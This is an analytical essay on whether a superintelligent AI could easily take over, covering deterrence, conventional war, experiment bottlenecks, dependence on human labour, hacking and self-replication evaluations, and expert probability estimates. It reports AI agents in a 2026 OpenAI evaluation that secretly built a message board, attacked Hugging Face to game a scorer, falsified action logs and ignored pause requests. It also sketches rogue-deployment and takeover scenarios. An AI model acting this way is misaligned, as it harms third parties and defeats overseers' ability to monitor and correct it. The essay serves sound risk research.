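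Pimpale and Winter-Levy disagree mainly about how quickly and cheaply each side could respond. Pimpale's forecast depends on large construction projects, which rivals could see. He accepts that they could respond by expanding their arsenals, negotiating a treaty or disrupting the leader's AI development, though he thinks disruption would work only if it came early. He has identified a serious danger, since deterrence could fail this way over a decade or so. But it gives little support to the premise that an AI could take over very easily, because an industrial effort of that size would need a great power's budget and years of political support.

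All of these writers are writing about governments, and deterrence might work differently on an AI. Pimpale observes that threats against a population don't deter a ruler who doesn't care about it. An AI that was indifferent to people would still have reason to avoid retaliation if its data centres and power supply were in the country that the missiles would hit. If it had copies in many countries, or if nobody knew which computers it was using, the victims might not know where to aim. Deterrence also works only against attacks that people recognise, and a government could hardly threaten a nuclear strike against software that its own ministries use and trust.

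### Better plans and faster decisions in war

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so an AI might still be able to beat them in a conventional war. The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, examines how much an AI would gain from making better and faster decisions than people. He expects both advantages to be real but smaller than they first appear.

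Opponents learn to be unpredictable, which limits how much better decisions help. In rock, paper, scissors, someone who picks at random will win a third of the games and lose only a third, even against the cleverest player. Weisiger argues that war is partly like this, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time. His main example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which depended on hiding the direction of the main attack. If the French and British had understood the plan sooner, they might have cut off and surrounded the German army. An AI might have recognized the plan as the best gamble available, but the plan could still have failed.

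The argument holds only while the unpredictable side keeps its choices secret. A player who knows the opponent's move in advance can win every game of rock, paper, scissors, and an AI that could read the other side's messages would have a similar advantage. So an AI's best chance of winning reliably may come more from spying than from skill at military strategy.

Weisiger considers cyberwar the most plausible area for an AI to far outperform people, but he notes that no cyberattack has yet disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had strong reasons to try. Operators can keep critical systems disconnected from outside networks, and he thinks an AI would have no reliable way around that. People have occasionally got around it, as when the Stuxnet worm reached Iranian nuclear equipment that was not connected to the internet. AI has also improved since Weisiger wrote, and Pimpale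 cites the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software vulnerabilities. The absence of a crippling attack by human hackers is therefore becoming weaker evidence about what AI could do.

Reacting faster gives an army only a limited advantage. When drones became important in Ukraine, both sides began to jam them and hang nets to stop them. Weisiger expects any weapon that gives one side a large advantage to become the other side's main target, and no system survives for long under so much firepower. An army run by AI would need constant replacements, and however quickly it reacted, it could advance only as fast as factories supplied them.

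These limits apply best to wars between well-equipped opponents. Weisiger accepts that the gap between modern armies and unprepared ones would grow, so an AI backed by a great power's forces could probably defeat many countries one at a time. He also writes about artificial general intelligence controlled by a state, and such a system may be much less capable than the superintelligence in the premise. Finally, he assumes that each side's army remains loyal. If rival armies all relied on AIs that cooperated with each other, those AIs would not have to fight through anyone's defences.

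Even if an AI won the war, people might still resist it. According to Weisiger, there is no perfect message that will persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and people who suspected that an AI had written the propaganda might resist harder. But an AI wouldn't have to persuade everybody. Cortés's career shows that a newcomer can gain a lot of power with the support of people who have their own reasons to want the existing rulers gone.

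### The time that experiments take

An AI might avoid these difficulties by inventing something that no army could resist, such as the molecular machines that Yudkowsky describes. But the need for physical experiments would slow it down. Testing a new material or medicine requires making it and observing what happens, and even a very intelligent experimenter has to wait for cells to grow.

Hendrik Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, simulated this problem in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). In the simulation, an agent makes progress by testing hypotheses one at a time. Some hypotheses are useful and others are a waste of effort. The agent can test some only after it has confirmed others, just as a chemist may have to make one compound before trying to make the next. Each test takes the same time for every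 agent.

Luuk represents intelligence by a number, *β*, between 0 and 1. At each step the agent has a probability *β* of picking the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. He sets *β* at 0.1 for an ordinary agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If a fraction *r* of the available hypotheses are useful, the chance of picking a useful one is

*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

When half the hypotheses are useful, this chance is 95% for the superintelligent agent and 55% for the ordinary one, so the first makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. When one in 20 is useful, the chances are 90.5% and 14.5%, and the ratio rises to 6.2. Superintelligence therefore helps more as useful hypotheses become rarer, but the ratio can never exceed 0.9/0.1, which is 9.

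Luuk ran each scenario 100 times and measured how long the agents took to make all the progress they could. The times below are averages, in units of one quick test.

| Scenario | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the knowledge in hand, no useless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| The same, with three useless hypotheses added for every real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
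| 10% of the knowledge in hand, nine useless hypotheses for every real one, quick digital tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| The same knowledge and proportion of useless hypotheses, physical tests 100 times slower | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |

The superintelligent agent's speed-up over the ordinary agent grows from 1.8 to 7.5 times between the first two scenarios, almost entirely because the ordinary agent gets slower. In the last scenario, the superintelligent agent has its largest advantage but still needs 979 units of time. Even an agent that always picks the best hypothesis needs 902. Luuk concludes that a large advantage over ordinary researchers need not mean rapid progress.

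He also added compulsory delays at ten important steps, such as waiting for someone's authorisation. In the digital scenario, these reduced the speed-up from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because the superintelligent agent had needed so little time without the delays that waiting now made up most of its total. An AI that could forge the authorisation would avoid that wait.

We can learn very little about a real superintelligence from the multiples. The maximum of 9 follows from Luuk's choice of 0.9 and 0.1, and he got a speed-up of 82 times when he compared the superintelligent agent with one that picked almost entirely at random. The time floor is more informative. A physical test takes 100 units, so the perfect agent's 902 units amount to about nine tests in a row. That would be about nine weeks if each test took a week, or nine years if each took a year. For a real invention, we would want to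 know how many tests have to be done in sequence and how long each takes, both of which the simulation assumes.

### Fewer and better experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments because it could use simulation and existing data, and Bostrom thinks it might infer a great deal from very little evidence. AlphaFold 2 gives these views some support, but it learned to predict the shapes of proteins by training on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. Its success suggests that an AI can do without new experiments in fields where people have already done many similar ones, but no such data would exist for a wholly new kind of machine.

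Luuk replies that reasoning becomes knowledge only when an experiment confirms it. His example is the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. The example shows that confirmation can be slow, but an AI may not need it before acting. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima was of a type nobody had exploded before. Its designers were confident because the mechanism was simple and they had measured the materials carefully. An AI could similarly choose designs with wide margins for error, though these would perform somewhat worse. Skipping the tests would be riskier the more new parts a design had.

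A superintelligence might also design better experiments, for example by testing many hypotheses at once, finding quicker substitutes for slow tests, or building instruments that show the answer directly. Luuk answers that someone would first have to test the new method itself. He accepts that later experiments could then be much faster, and that his simulation leaves this possibility out.

His argument that more informative experiments would make little difference is less convincing. He says his perfect agent already needs almost the smallest possible number of experiments, but that minimum holds only if each experiment tests one hypothesis. If one experiment could settle five hypotheses, two experiments might replace nine, except where one result has to come before the next experiment can begin. Running experiments in parallel has the same limitation, because more laboratories can test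 more things at once but can't finish a two-year study in one year.

The bottleneck probably prevents an AI from developing a new physical technology within hours or days, unless existing knowledge is enough to build it. Development over several years remains possible, particularly if people give the AI laboratories and are pleased with the results. The bottleneck is weaker for software, where an AI can run a test in seconds, and Luuk treats purely digital routes as the main exception to his argument.

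### Dependence on human labour

The last of RAND's four requirements affects nearly every route. An AI runs on chips that need electricity, cooling and repairs, and people now do most of the work of providing them. According to The Sociable, the RAND team expected the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down if a pandemic killed enough people.

How soon the AI stopped running would depend on which jobs it could not do. Power stations need fuel and attention within days or weeks, whereas a data centre might run for some time without new chips. If a tenth of the AI's remaining chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would still have about 35% of them after ten years, and it might have seized far more than it needed. To replace them, it would need one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that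 print the most advanced chips, and it buys parts from thousands of suppliers. So an AI could become able to keep itself running for a few years long before it could do so indefinitely.

Robots could end an AI's dependence on people. RAND warns in a paper on robotics and AI that a software update might one day be enough to put hostile AI in control of millions of robots. When an AI could rely on robots depends on how many there are and what they can do. If there were 100,000 robots capable of general repair work and the number doubled every year, it would take about ten years to reach 100 million. If it doubled every three months, it would take two and a half years. Companies would have good commercial reasons to build such robots, so an AI might be able to get them without doing anything hostile, by waiting and helping with the designs.

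The Existential Risk Observatory criticises RAND's view that an AI would need capable robots to carry out a biological attack, arguing that it might hire people instead. A takeover may also leave the whole workforce in place. Dependence on human labour is therefore a strong obstacle to early extinction but a much weaker one to takeover.

An AI's dependence on human workers does give people some power in the meantime. The engineers who keep the grid running could refuse to work, as long as they knew whom they were working for and were willing to cut off hospitals and homes along with the AI. Cutting the power to one data centre would probably be easier for them than cutting it to hundreds that also ran banks and water systems. So an AI that had spread widely through the economy could need people more than before and still be harder for them to switch off.

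### Which routes remain

Pimpale lists eight routes to a DSA that he considers worth studying: a disarming nuclear strike, drone swarms, chemical and biological weapons, the capture of industry, social engineering, cyberweapons, nanotechnology and "unknown unknowns". He doubts that an unknown route will come first, because an early superintelligence would probably reach technologies that people already foresee before stranger ones, and an actor afraid of losing its lead would take the first route that worked. He points out that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, some 30 years before anyone built one. The argument gives defenders a reason to study the routes they can name, although one successful prediction doesn't show how many weapons nobody predicted.

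None of the studies closes a route completely. They do show that routes which look very different can have the same weak points:

| Route | Can the AI rehearse it? | What must it hide? | What work does it need from people or robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming nuclear strike | No | Its preparations, some of them very large | Building and running the forces |
| Pandemic | Hardly | Its part in the attack | Keeping power and hardware going afterwards |
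| Warming gases | Partly | Industrial production | Running chemical plants |
| Conventional war | Partly | Its plans | Replacing lost weapons |
| New physical technology | Only through slow tests | What the technology is for | Laboratory work and manufacturing |
| Hacking | Often, and quickly | Its presence | Keeping hardware running |
| Persuasion and money | Yes, on a small scale | Its aims | Whatever it pays or persuades them to do |

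Hacking and persuasion do best in this comparison, because an AI can practise them and they leave the world's industry intact. An AI could also use them to get the laboratories, factories or weapons that the other routes require, so those routes are less independent than they look. If people could reliably detect an AI breaking into computers or recruiting helpers, they would block many of the routes at once.

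The same connection could also help the AI. Automated laboratories would shorten the experiments, and capable robots would reduce the AI's need for human workers. If people installed both and trusted an AI to run them, several routes that look impractical today could become practical within a few years of one another, before the AI had done anything hostile.

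## What tests and incidents show about present systems

No test measures whether an AI could take over the world, because nobody can stage a takeover as an experiment. Researchers can test an AI only for some of the abilities that most routes to takeover require, such as working for a long time without help, breaking into computers, copying itself, persuading people and helping with laboratory biology. An AI could do well on all these tests and still be unable to combine the abilities against people trying to stop it.

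The tests mostly show what an AI can do when told to. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an evaluation, which is some evidence of what AIs do without instructions.

### Long autonomous work

A takeover would probably be a long project. The best-known measure of the length of project an AI can handle comes from METR, a non-profit research organisation. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has each AI try every task six times. It fits a curve to the results to estimate how an AI's chance of success varies with the time a task takes humans. The AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has an estimated 50% chance of success.

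METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures how difficult a task the AI can do. An AI with an eight-hour horizon usually finishes its tasks several times faster than a person would. Its 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and its success rate on individual tasks can be higher or lower. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at another third.

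The latest time horizons are unreliable because the test has too few tasks hard enough to show where the best AIs begin to fail. The set METR introduced in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Since May 2026, METR has warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Cheating by models makes the problem worse. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and the result depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

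| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, although both describe the same model working on the same tasks.

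Even a precise 50% horizon would be weak evidence about the near-certain success in the easy-takeover premise. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones. By a rough calculation, an AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon one-fifth as long would have a 99% horizon of less than five minutes, if the same type of curve holds at higher reliability. An AI that checks its work and tries again could do much better on a project where it can correct its mistakes, but some steps in a takeover, such as a first open attack, might not allow a second try.

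METR's tasks are also tidier than a takeover would be. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and nobody is trying to make the AI fail. METR has found that AIs do worse on messier tasks, and that their results are substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

### Breaking into computers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test how well AIs can hack. To take full control of the network, an AI has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

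In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

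Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. Six successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, so the improvement from three to six could be luck. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for models now finishing at all, since none had done so before April.

They are still far from certain to finish. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, an AI that finished six times in ten would complete each step about 98.4% of the time. To finish 99 times in 100, it would have to complete each step about 99.97% of the time, failing about one-fiftieth as often.

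The simulation was also easier than a real attack on a careful opponent. AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. No defenders were active there, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it was inside, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the model's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process, so an attacker who could afford to let it process more might get better results.

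On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

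*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% with Sol to 100% with Astra, and success at simulated network attacks rose from 94% to 100%. But Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim, since a system can be well protected without having every available defence. The systems an AI would most need for a quick takeover, such as those that control nuclear weapons, are presumably among the best defended.

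Irregular also tested how well the models could evade detection, and Astra scored 52% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. This result matters more to the premise than the perfect scores, because an AI that was excellent at breaking in but often got caught would struggle to complete the covert phase of Bostrom's takeover scenario. It suggests that evasion hasn't improved as fast as attack. However, the 52% is an average over test challenges, so it doesn't give the chance that Astra would go unnoticed in a real network.

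### Copying itself and staying hidden

An AI that can run only on its developer's computers is easy to switch off once people decide to. To run elsewhere, it would have to get money and computing power, copy its weights to the new machines, start the copies and keep them running. AISI has tested parts of this process in controlled settings. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers tests up to 2025, two leading models succeeded at more than 60% of the self-replication tasks.

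AISI thought that a model's attempt to replicate itself would be unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and it had not seen a model try to do so spontaneously. A company selling computing power may check its customers' identities, and a developer may notice somebody copying enormous files. Passing tests of the separate stages also doesn't show that a model could carry them out one after another. But AISI's judgement concerned the models of 2025, and their successors are better at hacking, which could help with several stages.

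Without leaving a company's machines, an AI might be able to set up what METR calls a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running there without human knowledge or permission. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the agents then in use inside AI companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participating. It judged that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them highly robust. It expected this to change substantially within months.

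Takeover depends heavily on whether AI agents can make a rogue deployment robust, as well as start one. A hidden group of agents that engineers can find and delete in an afternoon has little time to turn its position into power, while a group that can survive repeated searches can wait for better models and join forces with them.

### Persuasion and biology

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AIs were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations show that the AIs affected people's behavior as well as their stated beliefs. An AI could also hold thousands of such conversations at once.

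However, the people in such an experiment give up little if they agree. An engineer asked by an AI to disable an alarm, or an officer asked to disobey orders, would have much more to lose, and others might be warning them not to trust it. The results are stronger evidence that an AI could raise money and recruit willing helpers than that it could persuade anyone to do anything, though willing helpers might be enough for many routes to takeover.

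In biology, AIs have improved most at answering questions. On AISI's tests, people with doctorates or equivalent experience score 38% in biology, and the best models now do far better. AISI cautions that knowledge alone is not enough to match an experienced researcher's help in a laboratory. In its tests, it has also seen considerable progress in models' ability to write experimental procedures and work out what went wrong with an experiment.

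In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work on a series of tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The main outcome was completion of the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group achieved, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either.

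Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. With numbers this small, the trial could easily have missed a substantial benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models has appeared. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks, but much weaker evidence about an AI that could hire trained biologists or operate an automated laboratory.

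### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages that other agents could read, and hundreds of agents were soon using the message board they had created. Many of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

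Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. According to their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents were on the main message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Most were instances of an internal model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype not intended for release.

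The agents don't seem to have wanted control of Hugging Face for its own sake. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a way to work out the answers to their tasks without solving them. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and they mainly hoped to learn how it worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the attack did not improve their scores.

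Hugging Face detected the intrusion, partly with AI, and cut off the agents' access by 13 July. It announced the attack three days later, before it knew whose agents were responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and access credentials. It found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

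OpenAI took longer to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. The repairs happened to wipe the board, and the agents built another when testing resumed. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations that day and traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents the next day.

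Preventing the attack might have been much easier than cleaning up after it. OpenAI already had a system that monitors its models' reasoning, but wasn't using it on these evaluations. When the company later ran it on the records, it found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a later test, the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer infrastructure when given the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. The incident is therefore poor evidence that such agents can beat good defences, and better evidence that a leading company may fail to use the defences it has.

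### Coordination without lasting control

The agents cooperated on a scale that nobody had documented before. They divided the work, and some specialised in giving orders. METR estimates that one agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents chosen at random had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in.

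These findings make a coordination DSA more plausible. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to communicate anyway, so separating AIs may not be enough to rule one out.

However, the agents had unusually good reasons to cooperate. Most were copies of one model and had similar tasks, so a trick that helped one would help many others, and they gave up little by sharing it. AIs planning a takeover would have to agree on what to do with the world afterwards, and they might come from different companies. The July agents also cooperated imperfectly. Some ignored requests to pause and interfered with others' work. A few saw what the group was doing, judged it unethical and left. Others were easily influenced. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

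METR found that the group of agents reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached. It couldn't tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction. By the end of the period it studied, the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer.

The incident shows very little about whether AIs could hold on to power once people were trying to remove them. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers, and each existed only as long as its test. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage would not depend on a test continuing. Early on 12 July, a large number of these tests ended together, for reasons METR could not determine. They included all of the attack's main coordinators that METR had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because the agents had found nothing useful about the scorer.

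The group did outlast its members, in that new agents could read what earlier ones had written and continue their projects. To stop such a group, people may have to shut down the agents and also find and close their shared records.

The agents' eventual discovery also doesn't show that agents determined to stay hidden would be found, because these agents were not trying very hard to hide from people. At least a fifth of those METR studied were interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed to falsify some entries, in small and obvious tests. They did this to deceive the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

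Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), written in a personal capacity. She compares the incident with publicly known cases of cheating from six months earlier, in which single agents altered a test or looked up answers they weren't meant to see. Taking those cases as the starting point, she feels that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to establish a persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company.

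In her scenario, that deployment recruits each new model during development and weakens the systems meant to detect it. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to the same AIs, until they control how it builds their successors. By then, governments and armed forces may also depend on these AIs, which would let the AIs seize power by force. Cotra adds that later groups could hide better, so there may be no other warning as clear as this one.

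One commenter objected that most of the ways an AI might take over, such as inventing advanced nanotechnology or seizing an army of robots, would not be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra's six months applied only to the first step, the rogue deployment. On this reading, she does not forecast when a takeover would happen, and her "50%" is not the probability of a takeover.

Cotra measures how far AIs have moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, and the change in half a year was very large. But a takeover also requires power over people who object to it. In her scenario, the AIs get most of that power later, from people who keep supplying them with computers and putting them in charge of things. People would therefore have several opportunities to stop the takeover before the AIs became sure of winning. They would first have to notice that something was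 wrong, and OpenAI took nearly two months to act on what one of its teams had seen in May.

### Uneven abilities and fast progress

AIs' best abilities are currently far ahead of their worst. Leading models find security flaws and answer biology questions better than many specialists, but in Irregular's tests the models evaded detection only about half the time. None of these tests comes close to showing that an AI could run a power station or keep a data centre supplied with parts. METR expects that if it could measure time horizons for all economically valuable tasks, they would range over several orders of magnitude.

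This unevenness weakens the claim that an AI has many possible routes to takeover. An AI whose hacking and persuasion failed would have few other options. If they worked, it could make up for some of the skills it lacks by using other people's, for example by stealing money to hire an engineer. But each person it hired would increase the chance that someone discovers the plan.

The gaps between fields may not last long enough to provide much safety. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended METR's method to other fields, including self-driving cars and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth from different starting points. Suppose an AI's time horizon in some field essential to a takeover is one-hundredth of its horizon in software. If that horizon doubles every seven months, as software horizons did on average between 2019 and early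 2025, it will reach the present software level in just under four years. If it doubles every four months, it will get there in a little over two.

By then the software horizon would also have grown, and the AI's abilities would be as uneven as before. That unevenness would not help its opponents if every ability it needed for a takeover were good enough.

AISI has repeatedly had to revise its estimates of how fast AI models are improving at hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably do was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether this is the start of a faster trend, and its highest estimates of task length depend on only six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. Still,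 the models have clearly improved. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

A test result showing that an AI can't do something can go out of date within weeks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes systems that control industrial equipment. In May a newer version of the same model finished it in three of ten attempts.

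Progress in one ability still doesn't guarantee progress in another, as the flat scores for evasion show. Better models also help defenders. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions in hours, a task that would normally have taken days.

Even then the defenders were at a disadvantage. Hugging Face's staff first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff had to run an openly released model on their own computers instead. In July 2026 AISI estimated that such models were four to seven months behind the best ones at hacking, so defenders who can use nothing else may face an attacker whose model is one or two doublings ahead of theirs.

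## Expert estimates of the chance of success

Most expert surveys ask for one overall figure for the risk from AI. That figure depends on when powerful AI will arrive, how well developers will control its goals, whether it will seek power and whether it would succeed. Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI is more useful here because he estimated the chance of success separately. Two groups of people then estimated that chance too.

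### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021 Carlsmith made public a draft of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), in which he estimated the chance that misaligned AIs would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe, in this sense, permanently ruins humanity's prospects, even if people survive. He divided the argument into six premises and estimated how likely each was if all the earlier ones were true:

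1. **Timelines (65%).** People will be able to build AIs that can plan, understand their own situation, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science and strategy.
2. **Incentives (80%).** People will have strong reasons to build and use such AIs.
3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** It will be much harder to build AIs that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
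4. **High-impact failures (65%).** Some of these AIs will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. **Disempowerment (40%).** Their power-seeking will permanently disempower practically all of humanity.
6. **Catastrophe (95%).** This will be an existential catastrophe.

The total is

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Carlsmith called this figure highly unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

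Changing only the disempowerment premise gives these totals:

| Chance of disempowerment | Total risk by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 40% (Carlsmith) | 5.1% |
| 90% | 11.6% |
| 100% | 12.8% |

Someone who agreed with Carlsmith about everything else could therefore end up with a ninefold higher or lower total depending on how hard they thought disempowering humanity would be. But keeping the other premises fixed may be unrealistic. An AI that could take over easily might do no visible damage until it was ready, in which case the $1 trillion of damage and the takeover would be the same event.

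By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. To reach 10% by changing only the disempowerment premise, he would have had to raise its probability to about 78%. Smaller increases across several premises would have the same effect, so we can't tell from the new total whether he had come to think takeover was easier.

### What the 40% refers to

The 40% is the chance that some power-seeking will, in Carlsmith's words as given in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), "scale (in aggregate) to the point of permanently disempowering all of humanity". This includes cases where many AIs gain power separately and cases where a takeover succeeds only after several others have failed, so it is not the chance that one AI would succeed if it tried. For example, if three independent attempts each had a 16% chance of success, the chance that at least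 one would succeed is about 41%.

The estimate also applies only to a world in which AIs have already done enormous damage by seeking power. Such AIs are probably quite capable, and people have failed to stop them early. But people in that world know they have a problem, which might make the next attempt harder.

Carlsmith's report doesn't assume that takeover would be easy, unlike the argument he reconstructed in 2024. If that assumption were true of the AIs he had in mind, and they wanted to take over, human disempowerment should be close to certain. The same 40% estimate could come from someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that these AIs could win easily, or from someone who is sure that they would face a hard struggle with uncertain results.

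### Reviewers and superforecasters

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, invited people to review his draft and give their own probabilities. He published 12 of the reviews, with a table of the estimates, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. An economist also reviewed the report but declined to make the review public. The reviewers included philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Several had already written about the risk from AI, so they were not a random sample of any profession.

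Eleven of the 12 gave a figure for disempowerment. Their median was 50%, but the answers ranged from well below 1% to 95%:

| Reviewer | Disempowerment | Overall risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95% | 65% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 2% |
| Eli Lifland | 80% | 30% |
| David Wallace | 75% | 2% |
| Neel Nanda | 64% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 50% | 12% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 3.5% |
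| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 20% | 0.5% |
| David Thorstad | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Far below 1% | Below 0.001% |

Two reviewers with low overall estimates still thought disempowerment was likely once things had gone badly wrong, which a single figure from each would not have shown. The software engineer put the chance at 90% but expected early warnings and corrections to prevent most high-impact failures. Wallace put it at 75% but saw only a 10% chance that anyone would build such AIs by 2070.

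Aschenbrenner thought people could correct failures fairly easily unless AI improved explosively or many AIs jointly deceived people for a long time. He expected many competing powers, better cybersecurity, control over computing hardware and help from other AIs. Kokotajlo was pessimistic about how well civilisation would respond, and noted many ways that useful warnings could fail to come. They disagreed about takeoff and defences as well as about how capable the AIs would be.

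Soares, the twelfth reviewer, combined the later premises and put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 95% if people could build such AIs and found them hard to align. He thought few AIs would be strong enough to do huge damage but weak enough for people to correct. If he is right, the fourth and fifth premises describe nearly the same event, and multiplying their probabilities as if they were separate obstacles makes the overall estimate too low. Soares suspected that he and Carlsmith also disagreed about how easily an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

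Superforecasters were much more sceptical about disempowerment. These are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. Good Judgment, a company that employs them, had at least 18 of them review the report. They worked alone at first, then questioned one another's views. Others joined before a final round in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Reviewers' median | Superforecasters' median |
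|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 5% |
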